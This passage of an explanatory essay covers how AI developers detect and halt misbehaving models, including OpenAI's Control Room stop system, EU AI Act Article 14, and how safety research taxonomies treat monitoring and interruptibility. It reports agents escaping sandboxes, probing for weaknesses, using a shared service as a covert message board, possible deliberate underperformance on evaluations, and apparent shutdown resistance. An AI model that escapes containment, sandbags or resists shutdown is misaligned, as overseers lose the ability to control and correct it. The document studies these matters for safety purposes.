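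The principle also depends on the monitor giving intermediate scores to the cases it would otherwise misjudge. The simple linear probe that missed nearly all the long attacks on Gemini gave them low scores, so a rule for uncertain cases would not have helped.

For the most serious alarms, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Here too, the default when in doubt is to pause, but the activity can continue during those 30 minutes.

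The halt goes through a separate system, Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because that software stores recent permissions for a short time.

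Control Room works much like the mechanisms in Schneider's theory. It enforces an exact rule, that a stopped job gets no more output, and it can block the next step because every request has to pass through it. But the rule is exact only because the monitors and staff have already made the difficult judgement about which jobs to stop.

### The agent that reached a chatbot

OpenAI had good reason to build a central switch. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a search task in a training sandbox found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The sandbox was supposed to have no general internet access.

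*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

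The table compares what happened with what the later arrangements would have achieved, assuming that they worked and that detection took just as long.

| Arrangement | Time from first query to halt |
| --- | --- |
| As it happened | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Staff take the full 30 minutes, then use Control Room | About 43 minutes |
| The alert triggers Control Room automatically | Under 13 minutes |
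| As above, with no 35-second delay | About 12 minutes |

OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but in a case like this one that would shorten the total by less than 5%. Detecting the first query within a minute would shorten it by nearly 90%.

Faster detection may be hard because some misbehaviour becomes recognisable only over a long series of actions. In another case that OpenAI described, a model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time no longer shows what a model is trying to do when it works for hours or days. A monitor that considers the whole series has better evidence, but by the time it has enough, the model has already taken most of the steps.

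The break-in that led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring happened in July, when its models got around their isolation during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had reached the internet through an internal service for storing software components, which they had also used as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and that staff began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

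The two incidents strongly support pairing monitoring with enforcement. After the July incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring. In September its monitoring detected an agent, but the automatic stop failed and the agent stayed online for another two and a half hours.

### The decision to resume

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks to two independent layers of the network. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company had to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, before it could resume. The company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one with improvements to alignment.

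Staff can justify a pause by saying that they don't know whether an alarm is false, but to resume they need positive grounds for thinking the system safe enough, which is what safety engineers mean by assurance. On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI.

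CrowdStrike, an outside security company, advised on the July investigation, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. But the advisory group that may review the decisions at each stage is internal, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so most of the people who judge whether work can safely resume belong to the organisation that wants to resume it.

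### What the 35-second limit covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the revised safeguards as layers, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. 日本時事新聞 explains how the emphasis changes as a model moves from training to public release.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
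| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for real work, isolation would interfere with that work, so the company depends more on how the model is disposed to behave. Enforcement built around the model is therefore strongest before release, and other safeguards increasingly replace it as people find more uses for the model.

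Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The 35-second figure does not apply to the company's public services, which run on a different, more centralised architecture with its own procedures for withdrawing a model.

The pause and the new system show that a leading company will interrupt valuable training for eleven days, and that it can build a stop into its computing infrastructure. Building it there matters because researchers write many separate programs to run their experiments, and a researcher who forgets to include a stop function no longer creates a gap. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, so an agent that attacked the switch would stop itself. This is close to the shutdown mechanism Carey recommended, which does not depend on the agent having the right beliefs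 or goals.

But the 35-second limit applies to the delay when the system works, whereas in September an automatic stop never happened. An engineer judging Control Room's reliability would want to know how often stop orders fail, including when a capable model has tried to interfere with them. Stopping an agent's output also doesn't recall messages it has already sent or end programs it has started on other people's computers.

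### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

A similar sequence can take months, with an evaluation as the signal and a restriction on release as the response. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets out protocols of this kind for severe risks. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, which the previous version defined as levels at which a model may pose severe risks. The framework gives a set of these levels for each type of risk, along with an approach to reducing that risk.

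Since version 3.0, a model that reaches certain levels has needed a safety case review before its public release and, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, before large-scale use inside the company. In the review, the team has to show that it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. The review before internal use is important because a model that works on a company's own code can do damage before any customer has access to it.

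Tests are periodic, so a model could pass a threshold between them. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, describes these as tiers below the critical levels, including those for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower tier gives useful warning only if the gap between it and the critical level is larger than the progress a model makes between tests.

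In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assessed a new model against both kinds of level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it covered outside testing, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Underperformance is a particular danger when safeguards depend on thresholds, because a model that did badly on purpose would stay below the threshold and avoid the safeguards.

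An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. The same problem affects promises to stop development, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common feature of companies' frameworks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework commits it to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued with smaller ones. Because the company had said only that Astra might qualify, it could slow down without deciding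 whether the promise to halt applied.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law puts monitoring and stopping in the same list. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

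- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

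The first item corresponds closely to monitoring in DeepMind's 2018 scheme, and the last two to enforcement. The second and third concern the judgement a person makes between monitoring and enforcement, which the reported definitions of the two leave out. A clear display and a working button won't help an employer if the recruiter who sees a strange ranking assumes that the software is right.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This reduces false alarms but slows the response.

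Article 14 sets no maximum time for a halt and no minimum rate of detection. A company could comply with a stop that takes 35 seconds or much longer, if that suited the risk. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so the article would not have applied to the training run that OpenAI failed to stop in September.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

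### The cost of stopping

A training run easily meets the requirement of a safe state because it can end. If a self-driving car's software stopped producing output on a motorway, the car would become more dangerous, so it needs a second system to bring it to the roadside. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent scans needs staff who can take over if it is halted.

Refusing all requests when Control Room fails, as OpenAI does, is sensible for research, where a mistaken halt wastes money and time. In a service that many people depend on, the same default would turn every fault in the switch into an outage. An operator who expects that will be tempted to set the threshold for a halt very high, or to let staff bypass it. Smaller interventions reduce the temptation. A company can suspend one account, withdraw one tool or return to an older model, and shut down the whole system only if those measures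 fail.

Public AI services are also hard to halt completely because they are built to keep running. Stan reports that large models run across data centres around the world, which engineers have designed to survive the failure of any single part, and that the developer may not control all of these centres.

American politicians disagree about who should control the switch. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the July break-in. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision with the companies. A company usually knows more about its own system and can act sooner, but it loses revenue during a shutdown. In September, as Stan reported, California's governor signed an order telling officials to work towards such a switch for the most advanced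 models and to test it regularly. That month, OpenAI did not discover that its automatic stop was faulty until it needed it, a problem that regular tests would address.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these mechanisms depend on somebody controlling the computers that run the model. Control Room can stop a job because the job has to get every piece of output from OpenAI's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them and run the model without using the developer's computers. The developer can remove the weights from its own site but cannot delete the copies or make their owners install a correction.

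Enforcement then passes to whoever runs each copy. A hospital running an open model on its own servers can add a monitor, set thresholds and switch the model off, perhaps more easily than if it depended on a distant supplier. These safeguards protect against accidents, but a user who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to install them. Publishing the weights gives everyone direct access to them. Dragan and colleagues point out that people with such access can bypass a model's guardrails, which is why Google DeepMind treats the theft of weights as a serious risk.

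The last decision the developer of an open model can enforce is whether to release it. Evaluations before release therefore have to meet a higher standard than they do for a hosted service, where a company that discovers a dangerous ability a month later can still restrict access. A government order to shut the model down could bind the developer and any hosting companies within the government's reach, but not someone running a private copy in another country.

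## How later classifications divided the category

Most classifications of safety research since 2018 have put detecting a misbehaving model and halting it under different headings, though OpenAI now treats them as steps in one procedure. CSET's overview of key concepts in AI safety kept DeepMind's three category names but changed the meaning of "assurance". *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which counted published papers for CSET, replaced assurance with interpretability.

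*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed problems for researchers to work on, while *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the literature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out a technical plan at Google DeepMind, and Shah and Farquhar described the safety team's work there as of July 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

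The table shows where the four parts of the 2018 category ended up.

| Scheme | Interpretability | Behavioural inspection | Interruptibility | Off-switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, overview | Assurance | Assurance, if it helps people analyse the system | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Toner and Acharya | Its own category | Testing and verification under robustness | "Corrigibility" under reward learning | "Failsafe" under robustness |
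| Hendrycks and colleagues | Monitoring | Monitoring | Alignment | Mentioned in passing |
| Ji and colleagues | Assurance | Assurance | Controllability, a separate objective | Controllability |
| Shah and colleagues | Support for both lines of defence | Evaluations, stress tests and monitoring | Close to some "safer design patterns" | A response within monitoring |
| Shah and Farquhar | Its own heading | Several headings | No heading | No heading |
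| The Singapore Consensus | Verification | Risk assessment before release, control afterwards | Control | Control |

A literature count and a research plan have different purposes, so a gap in the table doesn't show that anyone thought a topic unimportant.

### CSET's two versions

CSET described assurance as work to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. This covers most of what DeepMind called monitoring but leaves out correcting or stopping the system. A robotic vacuum cleaner with a clear display but no off-switch would meet the definition. CSET's decision to concentrate on technical problems rather than organisational ones, such as training operators, doesn't explain the omission, because interruptibility is a technical problem.

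Toner and Acharya took their categories partly from DeepMind's post and partly from a list of research topics by the funder Open Philanthropy. They chose robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They defined interpretability as research into the inner workings of models. Reward learning is research on how a system can learn its goals from people. They said the three categories were not a complete breakdown of the field, but gave no reason for leaving out enforcement.

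They used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by citation links. They chose keywords for each category and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read titles to narrow these down to 13, then sampled papers from each and kept the eight in which at least 40% looked relevant.

Two of the eight clusters are about interpretability, and they contain about a third of the 15,197 papers. One has 3,521 papers, mostly on making neural networks and other models easier to understand, and the other has 1,483 on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Toner and Acharya estimated that 86% of the first and 79% of the second were relevant, or about 4,200 papers in total.

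The keywords were much better suited to finding research on understanding systems than research on stopping them. For interpretability, Toner and Acharya searched for "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". Their list had no term for interruption, shutdown or off-switches. The nearest were "corrigibility", which they listed under reward learning, and "failsafe", under robustness. The counts therefore can't be used to compare the amount of research on the two halves of assurance.

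Adding "interruptibility" might not have changed the result, however. A cluster of 1,000 papers needed at least 50 with a keyword to make the first list, and research on interrupting learning agents was probably too small and scattered for that. Toner and Acharya also counted whole clusters, so some of this research may already be among the 4,039 papers in the reward learning clusters.

They warned that their results depended heavily on the initial keywords. For example, they left out "distributional shift", one of the three robustness problems in DeepMind's post, because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning.

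Their definition of interpretability also excluded some research on predicting a system's behavior from the outside. They rejected a cluster of 539 papers, mainly on how people and robots interact, because they judged only about 16% of it relevant. Some of its papers were about designing movements that let people infer what a robot will do next. That work would count as monitoring in DeepMind's scheme, though it does not study a model's inner workings.

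### Monitoring as a category of its own

Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI, including problems such as insecure software. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), this scope was wider than that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list that focused on alignment and robustness.

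The four areas correspond to different ways of reducing a risk, which Hendrycks and colleagues broke down as follows:

risk = how common a hazard is × exposure to it × how much harm it does

Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. Hendrycks and colleagues used a wet floor as an example. A fan dries it sooner (systemic safety), a warning sign keeps people off it (monitoring), and a young adult who slips is less likely to be badly hurt than an elderly person (robustness).

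Suppose the floor is wet for 10 hours a week, 20 people cross it each hour, and one crossing in 100 causes an injury. That makes two injuries a week, or one if the warning sign keeps half the people away. The sign prevents no injuries if everybody ignores it, so the example counts people's response to a warning as part of monitoring. The scheme has no separate place for research on making that response effective.

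Under monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues listed three problems:

- Anomaly detection warns operators about unfamiliar situations and new kinds of misuse.
- Representative outputs tell people when to trust a model and when to override it. If a model is well calibrated, for example, it rains on 70% of the occasions when it predicts a 70% chance of rain.
- Hidden functionality includes backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model, and abilities that its developers do not know about.

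All three received the top rating for importance. No other area did as well.

Intervention appears mainly as something that good monitoring makes possible, since a detector might trigger a fail-safe policy or help people decide when to stop an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues cited *The Off-Switch Game* under alignment, in a discussion of agents that are uncertain about their true objective or develop a goal of self-preservation. Their scheme therefore places the decision about when to use the switch under monitoring and the problem of keeping the agent from resisting under alignment.

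Ji and colleagues brought back the word "assurance" in a sense closer to the one safety engineers use. For them, it means gaining confidence that a system is aligned, especially before release. It covers safety evaluations, interpretability, and checks that a system respects human values. They place interruption and corrigibility under controllability, one of their four objectives for aligned systems. They use "enforcement" when discussing governance, to mean enforcing rules about how people develop and deploy AI.

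These classifications sort research by both area and objective, so a topic can have several objectives. Interpretability research, for example, has controllability as a secondary objective. Evaluations of extreme risks are one of seven kinds of work outside governance that have it as a main objective, and the other six are ways of training a system from feedback. This implies that people keep control of a system largely by training it well, which is close to DeepMind's 2017 decision to treat interruptibility as a specification problem.

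Ji and colleagues mostly limit assurance to measurement, but they briefly mention methods that intervene, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model or using a trusted AI system to supervise an untrusted one.

### Google DeepMind's later schemes

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by what developers would have to do about them. They concentrated on misuse, where a person is trying to cause harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.

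Their plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. At the model level, developers train the model to pursue the goals they intend. At the system level, monitoring, access controls and other security measures limit the damage if that training fails. Interpretability supports both lines. It could give overseers more information about a model's reasoning during training, and a monitor could use the model's activations after deployment.

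This arrangement separates interpretability from monitoring but joins monitoring to enforcement, because Shah and colleagues define monitoring as both detection and response. When a monitor flags an action, an operator can shut the system down, order a detailed audit, or replace the action with a safer one. Shah and colleagues think even a high-confidence alarm should usually lead to an audit, because a mistaken shutdown has such serious consequences. Another option is to have the model generate several actions and carry out the least suspicious. If all of them look suspicious, the operator has more reason to order an audit.

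The "safer design patterns" include something close to interruptibility. Developers could train a model to check with the user before an important and irreversible action, or to pause when the user's feedback is unexpectedly negative. Such a model would respond to people's interventions, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning rule that ignored them.

For misalignment, Shah and colleagues use "assurance" for stress tests, control evaluations and safety cases. In a control evaluation, testers prompt or retrain a model to attempt harm and measure how far it gets. The paper describes four kinds of safety case:

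- Inability: the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried.
- Supervision: if the system produced harmful outputs, people would notice and correct the problem in time to prevent the harm.
- Incentives: the training process gave the system the intended goals.
- Understanding: people have analysed the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

The supervision argument includes both monitoring and enforcement, the two halves of DeepMind's 2018 category. It is now one of several ways to justify confidence. Another would be an argument based on a deep understanding of the model, but Shah and colleagues consider that argument far out of reach at present.

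They recommend using different techniques for training and for assurance, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it, but they generally see no problem with using one technique both for tests before release and for monitoring afterwards. If developers plan to examine a model's activations in its final tests, for example, it may be wise to avoid using the same tools in training.

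A classification built on this principle would group probes, evaluations and monitors, and separate them from methods that train an agent to accept interruption. It would therefore also divide the 2018 category, though not between monitoring and enforcement.

By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the team's areas of work included agent control and monitorability, interpretability, alignment evaluations, and frontier safety, which covers severe risks from Google's most advanced models. Interruptibility and off-switches had no heading of their own, but the headings do not show how the team is organised, and related work appears under several of them. The investigation of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown is under interpretability, and tests of whether models can evade monitors are under monitorability. Under another heading, causal alignment, the team studies what experiments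 can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals, and hopes to develop a theory of "behavioural interpretability".

### Monitoring and intervention in the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on many earlier frameworks, including those of Hendrycks et al., Ji et al. and Shah et al. It sorts research into risk assessment, development and control. Control means monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. This is much closer to DeepMind's 2018 category of assurance than the Consensus's own definition of assurance is.

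The section on control reunites monitoring with intervention. It covers monitoring of users and of the system itself, off-switches, procedures for overriding a system, emergency response, and corrigibility. Some tools can be used for both monitoring and intervention. For example, mechanisms in computer hardware could show the company that owns it what people are running, and could block or halt jobs that fail an authentication check.

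This classification reunites only part of DeepMind's assurance category. It places interpretability under development, as a way to verify that a system meets its specification, and evaluations under risk assessment. But a monitor that reads a model's internal activity during use counts as control, so the same probe can belong to development or to control, depending on when someone uses it. Timing also defined DeepMind's category, though less strictly.

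The boundary also depends on what people count as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if the system includes the filter, but a form of control if the system is only the language model.

The contributors took their structure from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 and their meaning of "control" from engineering, and they did not present the result as a return to DeepMind's scheme. They also cited Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally has to be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety.

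Ashby's law gives a reason to connect control with understanding, but the connection is weakest for off-switches. A two-position switch can stop a very complicated model, if stopping is safe. When a system has to keep running, such as one driving a car on a motorway, the controller needs a much wider range of responses and has to know which one fits the situation.

### Possible reasons for the split

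The growth of interpretability research may help explain why people later separated it from interruptibility. The two already used different methods in 2018, so that difference alone cannot explain the separation. Toner and Acharya found that publications in interpretability clusters grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s, and a subject with thousands of papers is more likely to get its own heading. Expertise has also influenced how Google DeepMind divides its work. Shah and Farquhar explain that the interpretability team concentrates on problems where it has a comparative advantage, which are those that involve a model's internals or need deep investigation.

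The citation map is limited evidence for separate research communities. Interpretability papers are closely linked by citations, but the map also divides them into two clusters and robustness papers into three. If each cluster justified its own category, Toner and Acharya would have needed eight. They also never located the papers on interruption, so the map can't show how closely those papers are connected to interpretability.

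The shift from reinforcement learning agents to language models helps explain why monitoring became more prominent. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to the unexpected abilities of large pretrained models as a source of new safety problems. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. Users of an image generator discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. If developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, somebody has to look for its abilities by testing it or examining its internals.

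The same shift may have made interruptibility seem less relevant, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. Safe interruptibility is about agents that keep learning while people interrupt them, and developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. But the timing fits only loosely, because reinforcement learning was still a large part of Toner and Acharya's subject when they left interruption out of their keywords in early 2022. All three of their reward learning clusters were about interaction between people and robots.

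The 2025 Singapore Consensus then clearly included off-switches. It focused on general-purpose AI, including language models and agents that act with little human oversight. This suggests that interest in stopping AI systems depends more on how much they can do without people than on whether they are language models.

Demand for tests before release is the best-documented reason for giving evaluations a separate heading. Ji and colleagues based assurance on the need for confidence in a system before anyone deploys it. The Singapore Consensus states that existing regulations and company commitments require rigorous risk assessment, and that major deployment decisions depend on the results. Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse. A company making such a decision needs the results by a certain date, even if no one has worked out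 how to stop the model once it is in use.

Governments may also have encouraged research on interpretability. The European Union was a close second to the United States in papers in the interpretability clusters, with China much further behind. Toner and Acharya suggested that the EU's 2016 privacy law might be one reason. The law refers to a right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed someone's data, though lawyers dispute how far this applies to machine learning.

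But official demand can't explain why stopping AI systems lost its place, because governments have asked for that too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes a stop button as well as understanding and monitoring. Practical need has also brought monitoring closer to response. In their 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar report that monitoring experiments had become a priority a couple of years earlier, because it seemed plausible that Google DeepMind would soon need monitoring in practice. The team has since worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the company's internal agents.

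Interruptibility may have disappeared as a named topic for a simpler reason than any of these. In the early 2020s it was a small body of work, much of it proofs and gridworld experiments, and lists of active research areas tend to leave out small ones. Researchers could also reasonably treat an agent's incentive to avoid interruption as an alignment problem and the mechanism for stopping the agent as an engineering problem, which would leave no need for a separate category called interruptibility.
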